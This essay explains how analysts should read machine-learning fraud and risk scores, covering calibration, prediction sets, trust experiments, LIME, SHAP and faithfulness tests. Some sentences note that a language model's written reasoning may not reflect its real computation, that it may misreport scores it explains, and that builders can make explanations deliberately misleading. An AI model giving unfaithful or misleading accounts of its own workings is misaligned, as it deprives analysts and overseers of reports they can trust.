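An analyst can safely convert a score into one of these terms only after making the checks above. Taken at face value, a score of 0.8 becomes "highly likely". With the correct base rate, it becomes "remote chance", or "highly unlikely" if she counts the new device twice. If she knows only that the model flagged a transfer, the probability of fraud is 15%, which is also "highly unlikely".

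A calibrated score of 0.77 falls in a gap between two of the Yardstick's ranges, so the analyst has to round it to fit a term. The guidance prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That reason is weaker for a machine's score, which comes from data. But if nobody has tested the score's calibration, its two decimal places are no more trustworthy than an analyst's guess. PHIA requires analysts who use any other probabilistic language to explain what it means, and that requirement would seem to cover a machine's score.

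Officials also convert words back into numbers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains how the government compares national risks, uses the Yardstick to score terrorist and cyber attacks. Assessors combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability into one percentage, so that the government can plot attacks and non-malicious risks on the same chart. Two equal percentages on that chart may rest on very different evidence.

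British analysts also give their judgements a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information behind the judgement, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the situation is. An analyst can therefore call an event "likely" with low confidence. The distinction between likelihood and confidence resembles the one between noisy cases and missing data, but is broader. At the bank, a judgement about the payment through the new service would warrant lower confidence than one about the domestic transfer, even though both payments score 0.5.

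Hughes and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, propose a way to fit AI systems into this scheme. The analyst would start with technical metrics, such as error rates, precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of frauds that the model catches), and information about where the model and its training data came from. She would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, then combine those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help her choose the Yardstick term and the statement of analytical confidence.

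The proposal suits ministers and senior officials, who have little time and expect to take ratings at face value. But a single rating loses information the analyst needs. The worthless model that flags nothing is 99% accurate at the bank and perfectly consistent, so it could earn a high rating. The useful model has a recall of 90% and a precision of 15%, and no single figure conveys both. A rating of the whole model is also little help with an unusual case, and it does not show which facts the model has already used. Hughes and colleagues recommend making technical details available to readers who ask for them, which would help. It would also be sensible to keep doubts about the model in the confidence statement, because a poor test record is a reason for less confidence in the estimate, not necessarily for a lower probability.

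### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives the analyst a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a number attached. Its guarantee is that the set will contain the true answer at a rate chosen in advance:

Pr(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 0.1, at least 90% of sets should contain the truth on average. Hullman and colleagues explain the common version, called split conformal prediction. Suppose a security analyst wants to know which family a piece of malicious software belongs to, and a model gives a probability for each family. The method has four steps:

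1. Developers set aside 999 samples whose families they know and which the model has not seen.
2. For each sample, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true family. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the 999 results from low to high and take the 900th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new sample, the set includes every family for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.8, which means every family with a probability of at least 0.2.

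If the model's probabilities for the new sample are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 across four families, the set contains the first two families. If one family has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that family. A larger set therefore signals more uncertainty.

The guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities aren't calibrated, as long as the old and new samples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new sample's result is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the results, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest. If criminals change their software after the developers choose the threshold, the samples are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee fails. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that it may also fail when reasonable people would label the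 same sample differently.

The 90% is an average over many cases and does not apply to the set on the analyst's screen. Hullman and colleagues found published work that misread it as a personalised measure of uncertainty. Coverage can be far above 90% for common cases and far below it for rare ones. At the bank, if a system returned the set "honest" for every transfer, the set would contain the truth 99% of the time but miss every fraud. Developers can aim for 90% coverage within each group of cases, but they need more data. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proposes a method for data with rare classes and finds more even results across classes, although it tested the effect on decisions only with simulated users.

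A prediction set also doesn't rank its members, so the analyst must choose among them herself. Picking the action with the least bad worst case is cautious, but it would be a poor rule for a bank that cannot hold every doubtful payment. Researchers are still working out how best to turn a coverage guarantee into a decision, the subject of *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026).

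*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people can use prediction sets. In its preregistered randomised trial, members of the public identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most probable answers, and others saw conformal sets, which varied in size and averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, depending on the task. Both kinds of set had about the same chance of containing the correct answer. In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three fixed answers, so the varying size seems to have helped. But no group saw a single answer with a probability, so the trial does not show that a set works better than a number. Sets are probably more useful to someone choosing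 among twenty malware families than to a fraud analyst, for whom an uncertain set can only contain both "fraud" and "honest".

### Experiments with displayed confidence

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people use a probability when they see one. They recruited 72 online workers to guess whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a guess, saw information from a model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some read how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

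Participants who saw the model's confidence figures relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. But showing the figures did not make people's final answers more accurate. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, and when it was low, their own judgments were no more accurate than the model's. The experiment was small, with nine people in each of eight conditions, but this explanation is plausible. An analyst can use a calibrated score to judge when to doubt the model, but that improves her decision only if she has better information to rely on instead.

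Zhang and colleagues also came close to testing double counting. They told half of the participants that the model had not considered marital status, the most informative fact on the screen, and labelled it as extra information for them. These participants relied on the model about as much as the others did. This was reasonable, because the models with and without marital status were almost equally accurate, but it is no evidence that telling people what a model lacks is enough to make them use the missing fact well.

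Later experiments examined confidence scores that did not match the AI's accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people who saw an underconfident AI rejected its advice too often and so gained less accuracy from it. People can learn to correct for such errors if they quickly find out whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge, from an AI's confidence alone, whether its answer was correct, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

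Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. Feedback gradually changes both b and w. The base-rate correction at the bank has the same form, with w = 1 and b ≈ −4.6. This shift is far larger than the experiment required, because Li and Steyvers moved the AI's log-odds by only 1. They also made correct and incorrect answers unusually easy to separate. A fraud analyst, who may wait weeks to find out whether a transfer was fraudulent, would learn more slowly. An intelligence analyst who never finds out the outcome could not correct the scores this way.

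Stating a model's overall record seems to have a limited effect too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants heard that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly by themselves and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, so they must have rejected many correct answers if the AI performed as stated. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict people's decisions to switch. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of advice more than the AI's stated confidence did.

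Language models add another difficulty because they usually give the reader fluent prose and no probability. To measure how much is lost, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability that readers gave after seeing the model's written explanation. The experiments involved 301 people and three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

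Readers generally thought the models more accurate than they were, and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this second ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers scored only about 0.6. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. This is a warning for intelligence services that plan to let such models draft assessments, although most participants were not experts in the subjects, and a specialist might catch more mistakes.

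Wording can close part of the gap. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some answers with phrases such as "I am not sure". Among the responses where this wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The readers' own answers did not become more accurate, probably because, like the participants in the census experiment, they had little knowledge of their own to use when the model was unsure.

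Hedging that doesn't track the model's accuracy is less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which hedged language made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Matching words to internal probabilities also helps only if those probabilities are informative. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* reports that the language model Qwen3-14B, when asked to predict review scores, put nearly all the probability on a single score. A system that translated such probabilities into words would sound certain to the analyst, even about a review on which human readers might disagree.

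## How can a model, or a single prediction, be explained?

To use a score of 0.83 properly, an analyst needs to know which facts the model used and how much each one mattered. If the model is simple enough, she can read this from the model itself. If it is opaque, developers have to compute a separate explanation, either of the model's general behaviour or of a single output.

### Models that people can read

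A point scorecard lists facts and gives each a number of points, which the analyst adds up. Banks have long used scorecards to decide on loans. Suppose the fictional bank scored the £4,800 transfer this way:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Payee added within the last day | +60 |
| Amount above £3,000 | +30 |
| Sent between midnight and 5 a.m. | +20 |
| Customer for more than ten years | −10 |
| **Total** | **100** |

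Developers usually obtain the points by fitting a linear model to the log-odds of fraud and rounding its weights. Suppose a transfer with no points has odds of fraud of 1 to 200, and every 10 points double the odds. Then 100 points multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, giving odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of about 84%. If the analyst discovers that the payee is an old one whose details the bank had re-entered, she can subtract the 60 points herself, which lowers the probability to about 7%.

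A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The first question in the bank's tree might be whether the payee is new. If so, the next might be whether the amount is above £3,000, and the last whether the customer's device is new. The analyst follows a single path to the result. In a tree, the effect of one fact can depend on others, which isn't possible in a simple scorecard. But a tree with hundreds of branches is hard to read, and so is a model that combines hundreds of small trees.

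A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the fixed points with curves:

log-odds of fraud = b + f₁(amount) + f₂(hour) + f₃(age of payee) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that the model learns from the data. The curve for the amount might rise steeply up to £5,000 and then level off. Anyone can inspect the whole model by looking at one chart per feature. A basic GAM adds up separate effects, so it cannot capture when two facts are harmless individually but alarming together. Developers can add terms for particular pairs of features, but each one makes the model harder to read.

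*Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) compared readable and opaque models on the same card payments, of which 3.49% were fraudulent. The models used only 24 of the 433 available features, chosen because they had some description of their meaning. A decision tree had an AUC of 0.706, almost the same as the 0.709 of gradient boosting, which combined 100 trees. Gradient boosting had a larger lead, 0.789 to 0.752, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Logistic regression, the kind of linear model behind most scorecards, had an AUC of only 0.533, little better than guessing. The comparison gives some support to Rudin's claim that readable models can match opaque ones, provided the tree was small enough to read. It also suggests that a bank should try several kinds of readable model before concluding that none is good enough.

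### Summaries of an opaque model

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on each feature. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the procedure. At the bank it would work as follows:

1. Measure the model's performance on past transfers with known outcomes, and call the result s.
2. Shuffle one feature, such as the age of the payee, so that each transfer gets another transfer's value while everything else stays the same.
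3. Measure the performance again. Repeat the shuffle K times and average the results.
4. Subtract that average from s.

importance of feature j = s − (1/K) Σ sₖⱼ

In this formula, sₖⱼ is the performance after the k-th shuffle of feature j. Suppose the model catches 90 of 100 frauds among 10,000 transfers. After a shuffle of the payees' ages, it catches only 55 but flags the same number of honest transfers. The importance of this feature is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 if performance is measured by recall, but only 0.0035 if it is measured by accuracy, because the model makes 35 more mistakes in 10,000 cases. An analyst who sees a ranking of features should therefore ask which measure of performance the developers used.

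The ranking doesn't show whether a new payee raises or lowers the score. It can also understate the importance of features that overlap. If new devices mostly appear on unfamiliar networks, shuffling the device data barely reduces the model's performance because the model still has the network data, and vice versa, so both features look unimportant. scikit-learn recommends grouping such features and keeping one from each group.

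The result also applies only to the model tested, and another equally accurate model might depend on different features. If a bank's model barely uses the hour of the transfer, for example, the hour may still be useful for detecting fraud. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) therefore proposes measuring how much any model in a particular set may rely on a feature.

A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes with one feature. To find the value for 2 a.m., the bank would set the hour to 2 a.m. for every transfer in its data, leave the other features as they were, and average the model's scores. It would then repeat this for every other hour. The formula is:

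average score at value v = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of case i)

Here f is the model, and the sum runs over all n cases. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, notes that such a plot shows cause and effect within the model, but not necessarily in the world. If scores fall when the bank sets the hour to noon in every case, that shows how the model uses the hour, but moving the payments themselves to noon would not prevent fraud.

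The average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a night-time transfer raises the score by 0.10 for personal accounts and lowers it by 0.10 for business accounts, which often send wages overnight. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the plot is flat and the hour seems not to matter. Julia Herbinger, in a dissertation at the University of Munich, calls this aggregation bias and proposes separate plots for regions of the data where a feature has similar effects. A simpler remedy is to draw one line for each transfer instead of an average.

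The method can also create impossible cases. In an example from Molnar's chapter, a model predicts walking speed from height and weight. To find the average prediction for a height of two metres, the method combines that height with everyone's weight, including weights below 50 kg. At the bank, it might combine a payee added an hour ago with a record of 20 earlier payments to that payee. The model then scores transfers unlike any in its training data, and those scores affect the plot.

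A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque one. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes three steps: train the opaque model, use it to make predictions on a new dataset, and train a readable model to reproduce those predictions. The readable model learns from the opaque model's scores, not from the true outcomes. Developers usually measure the imitation with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (surrogate's score − model's score)² / Σ (model's score − model's average score)²

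A value of 1 means the surrogate imitates the model perfectly. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, recommends this measure but warns that a surrogate simple enough to understand often misses complicated relationships between features.

A surrogate can have a high R² and still fail on cases that matter. Suppose the bank's model gives 100 transfers a score of 0.9 and the other 9,900 a score of 0.005. A surrogate reproduces every score except for ten of the 100 high ones, which it puts at 0.005. Its R² is still about 0.90. But if those ten are all the suspicious transfers from business accounts, an analyst who reviews business accounts would be worse off for having read the surrogate.

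### Model cards

None of these summaries shows how often the model is right. That information belongs in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card states who built the model, what they intended it for and which uses they advise against. It also describes the training and test data, the performance measures, and the results for different groups of cases.

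The breakdown by group is often the most useful part for an analyst. Suppose the bank's model catches 90 of 100 frauds. A card might also show that the model catches 78 of 80 on personal accounts but only 12 of 20 on business accounts. The analyst would then know to give unflagged business payments a second look.

A card covers only the groups its writers thought to test. If nobody compared new customers with existing ones, the average can hide the model's weakness on either group. The card also goes out of date when the bank retrains the model or criminals change their methods, so its date matters.

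### LIME

The most common explanations of a single prediction give each feature a number for its contribution to the score.

A small example makes these methods easier to compare. Suppose a customer makes a transfer from a new device to an overseas payee, and the bank's model uses only these two facts. It gives these scores:

| | Domestic payee | Overseas payee |
|---|---|---|
| **Known device** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
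| **New device** | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. It has four steps:

1. **Perturb the case.** Make many variants of the transfer by changing some of its features, for example replacing the new device with a known one.
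2. **Query the model.** Obtain the model's score for each variant.
3. **Weight by closeness.** Give more weight to variants that resemble the original transfer.
4. **Fit a simple model.** Find the simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that best matches the scores. Its weights are the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

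Here f(z) is the opaque model's score for variant z, g(z) is the simple model's score, and π(z) weights the variant by its closeness to the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and might rule out any explanation with more than ten features. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

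The two-feature example has only four possible combinations. Suppose each changed feature halves the weight, so that the original transfer has a weight of 1, the two variants with one change have 0.5 each, and the variant with two changes has 0.25. The best-fitting simple model is then:

g = −0.03 + 0.30 × (new device) + 0.30 × (overseas payee)

The explanation gives the original transfer a probability of about 0.57, close to the model's 0.60. For a domestic payment from a known device, it gives −0.03, which is not a possible probability. The explanation is local in that it describes the model reasonably well near this transfer but badly elsewhere.

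The contributions also depend on what counts as near. If each changed feature cut the weight to a tenth instead of a half, both contributions would be about 0.37 instead of 0.30, even though the model and the transfer were the same. The ICO warns that there is no settled way to define this neighbourhood, and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations.

With dozens of features, LIME has to sample from a huge number of possible variants. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. For a text, they made the variants by removing words. They acknowledged that some behaviour cannot be expressed in the chosen terms. Highlighting parts of a picture, for instance, will not explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". They also noted that software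 can measure how well the simple model fits the nearby variants and show this to the user. An analyst should have that figure, because a poor fit means the listed weights describe the model badly even for her case.

LIME's short lists of features are easy to take in. CREST notes that people can usually hold five to nine features in working memory, but that they are also good at inventing a story for any combination they are given.

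### SHAP and the Shapley calculation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a score among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a fair way to share a payment among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payment is the difference between this transfer's score and a baseline.

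To apply the rule, one adds the features in every possible order, records how much the score rises or falls when each feature joins, and averages the results for each feature. The formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that does not include i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, f(S) is the score when the model has only those features, and f(S ∪ {i}) is the score with feature i added. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

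Take the transfer from a new device to an overseas payee, with an ordinary domestic payment from a known device as the baseline. There are two features and therefore two orders:

- If the new device comes first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.20, so the device adds 0.10. The overseas payee then raises it from 0.20 to 0.60 and adds 0.40.
- If the overseas payee comes first, it adds 0.10, and the new device adds 0.40.

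The contribution of the new device is therefore:

φ = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

The overseas payee also contributes 0.25. The analyst sees a baseline of 0.10 and two equal bars of 0.25, which add up to the score of 0.60.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up contributions, only those using this rule satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, and a feature absent from the case must contribute zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's contribution must not fall. LIME, with its usual settings, breaks at least one of these conditions. In the example above, its simple model gave the transfer 0.57, not 0.60.

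The two bars hide the interaction between the features, which produced most of the rise in the score. A new device alone adds 0.10, and an overseas payee alone adds 0.10. Together they add 0.50, so 0.30 of the rise comes from the combination:

0.60 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30

*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its features. Each feature gets its own 0.10 plus half of the 0.30, or 0.25 in total. A model that scored 0.35 with either feature alone and 0.60 with both would have no interaction, yet it would produce the same two bars.

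The difference matters if, for example, the customer confirms that she has bought a phone and the analyst wants the score for a known device. Subtracting the bar from the score gives 0.35, which is right for the model without an interaction, but the bank's model would give 0.20. *Shapley Values*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, warns against reading a Shapley value as the change in the prediction after removing the feature.

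In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) examined pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values in eight real datasets. In 45% to 57% of the pairs, the two features affected the prediction in different ways. Oh proposes giving each feature a label as well as a number. A feature is "amplified" if the others strengthen its effect, "redundant" if they already have much the same effect, and "gated" if they weaken or switch off its effect without replacing it. In the bank's example, the new device adds 0.10 alone and 0.40 alongside an overseas payee, so its label would be "amplified". The labels depend on the user's choice of threshold for the smallest effect worth reporting.

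Software can also calculate interactions directly. *shapiq* (2024) describes a program that does this for any number of features, whereas the standard SHAP package handles only pairs, and only for tree-based models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that interactions are central in many applications, such as drug combinations. They probably are in fraud detection too, where a criminal may try to make each detail look ordinary. A tool that shows analysts SHAP bars should at least mark the strongest interaction.

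The baseline is also a choice, and it affects the explanation. It is usually the average score over a reference set of past cases. Molnar's chapter gives the example of a model that predicts the sex of penguins. For one male bird, bill length contributed most to the prediction when the reference set contained every species, but body weight contributed most when it contained only the bird's own species. Psychoula and colleagues found that explanations of random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks changed noticeably when they switched the reference set from honest payments to fraudulent ones. Both sets are valid, but the analyst needs to know which one was used, because comparison with honest payments shows what makes a transfer unusual, while comparison with frauds shows how it differs from other frauds.

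Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added. With 24 features there are about 16.8 million combinations, so most software relies on sampling. With 600 reference payments, Psychoula and colleagues needed about four seconds to explain one logistic regression score and 120 seconds to explain one from gradient boosting. LIME took four to five seconds for either. At 120 seconds each, explaining 200 alerts would take more than six hours of computing. Methods written for one type of model are faster than the general methods used in this study, which work with any model.

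### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have altered the outcome. Dandl and Molnar give its general form as "If X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred". Suppose the bank flags any transfer that scores above 0.5. The transfer from a new device to an overseas payee scored 0.60, and two counterfactuals are equally simple:

- If the customer had used a known device, the score would have been 0.20 and the bank would not have flagged the transfer.
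- If the payee had been domestic, the score would also have been 0.20, with the same result.

Together, these show that the alert depends on the combination of features, which the SHAP bars did not show. They also suggest checking by phone whether the device is the customer's own. If it is, the main reason for the alert disappears.

A tool that shows only one counterfactual would give the analyst an incomplete explanation, and with dozens of features there may be hundreds to choose from. The ICO warns that the selection can seem arbitrary. Some counterfactuals are also no use to her, such as learning that the bank would have released the £4,800 if the customer were twenty years older. The bank should also be careful about who sees a counterfactual, because a criminal who learned that a month-old payee avoids the alert could wait a month before making the payment.

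CREST recommends letting analysts ask their own "what if" questions by changing a feature and watching the result. This avoids the problem of selection and lets the analyst test the fact she already doubts. However, she still learns only how the model would respond. If the score falls when she changes the device, that is not evidence that the real transfer is honest.

An explanation by similar cases shows the analyst past transfers that resemble the new one, with their outcomes. For the £4,800 transfer, the system might retrieve five payments between £4,000 and £6,000, all sent at night to payees added less than a day earlier. If investigators had confirmed four of them as fraud, she could open those files and see how the criminals had worked. She might notice that all four customers had received a call from someone claiming to be the bank, which none of the model's features record.

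Which cases the system returns depends on how it measures similarity. If it gives the amount more weight than how new the payee is, it may return five large payments to long-standing payees, none of them fraudulent. "Four out of five" also doesn't mean an 80% probability of fraud. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and if the bank keeps detailed files only on transfers it investigated, frauds will be far more common in those files than among all transfers.

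The cases may also have had nothing to do with the score. A search tool can find similar transfers without using the model, and its results are then extra evidence about the transfer, not an explanation of the model. To explain the model with examples, developers have to find the training examples that most influenced the score, or use a model that reaches its answer by comparing the case with stored examples. A screen that displays "similar cases" should make clear which of these it shows.

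### Explanations of a language model's answer

A language model's output may be several pages long, so a list of features with numbers is of limited use. Analysts may instead get cited sources or written reasoning, and researchers can also inspect the model's internals. These three provide quite different kinds of evidence.

Cited sources are the most useful kind of explanation for an analyst today. Many systems search a collection of documents, give the model the passages they find, and attach references to its answer. Suppose a draft assessment states that a shipping company changed its name in March and cites a port authority report. The analyst can open the report and, if it supports the statement, rely on the report instead of the model. References also help her meet PHIA's requirement to keep a fully referenced version of her work. But a genuine reference may not support the sentence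 it follows, and the search may have missed a contrary report.

Written reasoning is text in which a model sets out intermediate steps before or alongside its answer. Many current models produce it, although some suppliers show users only a summary. The analyst can check the claims in it. For example, if one step assumes that two companies with similar names are the same firm, she can look them up. The stated steps may differ from the model's actual computation, so they aren't a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

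A bank can also ask a language model to put another model's score into words, as in the proposal for payment scores described earlier. The text could misreport the figures it is meant to explain unless something checks it against the recorded evidence. The ICO says that systems that explain themselves can give users false reassurance, especially if they seem human, so it recommends stating uncertainty and error rates in the explanation itself.

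Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between receiving a text and producing an answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal pattern that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. An experiment like this is much stronger evidence about the model's computation than anything the model writes about itself. But the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and people needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. It also requires access to the activations, which customers of a commercial service normally lack. For now, the method is suited to researchers and specialists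 who test models, and not to analysts who have only a few hours to finish a report.

### Choosing the tool or judging the alert

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a prediction, which a person needs before acting on it, from trust in a model, which a person needs before putting it to use. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) illustrates the difference with a judge and a minister of justice. The judge must decide whether to believe one defendant's predicted risk of reoffending, while the minister must decide whether courts should have the system at all. An analyst may face both decisions, and most explanations help with only one of them:

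| Explanation | "Should I use this tool?" | "Should I believe this alert?" |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | She can compare every rule with what she knows | She can recompute the score and correct a wrong fact |
| Permutation importance, partial dependence | She can see whether the model depends on sensible features | Little help |
| Surrogate model | She gets an approximate set of rules to criticise | Risky, as it may be wrong about this case |
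| Model card | She can look up error rates for work like hers | She can see how often similar alerts are right |
| LIME, SHAP | Little help from one case, more from a varied sample | She can see which facts to verify |
| Counterfactual | She can see whether trivial changes reverse the output | She can see which fact would change the result |
| Similar past cases | Little help | She can compare the alert with known outcomes |
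| Cited sources | A sample shows how often the citations hold up | She can check the evidence for a statement |

LIME and SHAP describe why the model raised an alert, but they don't show whether the alert is correct. If "payee added an hour ago" is listed first for the £4,800 transfer, the analyst still has to find out whether the payee is new and whether the customer has a good reason to pay a stranger at two in the morning.

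Explanations of single cases can also help someone judge the whole tool if she reads enough of them. Ribeiro and colleagues propose selecting a small, varied set of cases that covers the model's most important features. In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted online messages as being about Christianity or atheism was right 94% of the time on test data. For one message, LIME's list included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. That one explanation would give a reader good reason to distrust the classifier, even when its predictions were right.

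## Is the explanation true to the model?

A list of words such as LIME's can reveal a flaw in a classifier only if the classifier depended on those words. Otherwise the list would mislead the reader, however sensible it looked.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader, but it may still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose the fictional bank's screen explains the score for the £4,800 transfer by listing the new payee and the late hour, when the model raised the score mainly because the customer had left the payment reference blank. Most fraud analysts would find that explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful. "Blank payment reference" would be faithful, although the analyst might dismiss it as an odd reason to suspect fraud.

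The difference affects what she does next. If she discovers that the payee is an old one whose details the bank re-entered, she will assume the score should be much lower, although correcting that detail would barely change it. She will also have no reason to look at the payment reference.

A faithful explanation can be useful because it is implausible. If the model made a mistake for a silly reason, a faithful explanation will look silly, which can warn the analyst. A developer who chooses an explanation method because its results look sensible might remove that warning. A model's builder can also make its explanations misleading on purpose, so a bank shouldn't treat a supplier's explanations as proof of how the model works.

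### How researchers test faithfulness

Many tests of faithfulness observe a model only through its scores, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Deletion tests remove facts from a case and measure how much the score changes. Two common ones, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed for text, are:

sufficiency = score for the full case − score with only the listed facts

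comprehensiveness = score for the full case − score without the listed facts

The sufficiency figure should be low, which means the listed facts nearly reproduce the score by themselves, and the comprehensiveness figure should be high, which means the score drops a lot without them.

Suppose one explanation of the £4,800 transfer names only the new payee and another names only the amount. The full score is 0.83, and the tests give these results:

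| Explanation | Score with only this fact | Sufficiency | Score without this fact | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Amount | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The new payee scores better as an explanation on sufficiency, and the amount scores better on comprehensiveness. This can happen if a large amount is suspicious mainly when combined with the late hour, while a new payee is fairly suspicious on its own.

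Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between either of them and a third. The third test changes features at random, uses the explanation's numbers to predict how the score will change, and averages the squared errors. They argue that no test is neutral and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. An analyst who has time to verify one fact should prefer comprehensiveness, because she wants the fact whose correction would lower the score most. An auditor who asks whether the stated reasons were enough to justify an alert should prefer sufficiency. A supplier's claim that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless it names the test.

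Deletion is also difficult in practice, because every transfer has an hour. A tester can only "delete" the hour by replacing it with something else, which can create impossible cases, as in a partial dependence plot. One remedy, Remove and Retrain, deletes the supposedly important features from the training data as well and trains a new model without them. If the new model performs almost as well, the features mattered less than the explanation suggested. But the new model may work differently from the one in use, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model.

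Researchers can also test a method on a model whose logic they already know. The bank could apply SHAP to its point scorecard, with a transfer that scores no points as the baseline. SHAP should then recover the 60 points for the new payee, the 30 for the amount, and so on. A method that failed this test would be a poor choice for an opaque model, but passing would not guarantee good results on one, because the scorecard lacks the interactions between facts that an opaque model may contain.

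Psychoula and colleagues ran a similar test on card payments, using the weights of a logistic regression as the truth. For a single transaction, LIME's ten most important features included seven of the ten with the largest weights, and SHAP's included eight, though the order varied. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the weights describe the whole model and the explanations describe one case. SHAP's explanation of an autoencoder, a neural network used to detect unusual payments, shared only four features with the regression, but it could still be faithful if the autoencoder works differently.

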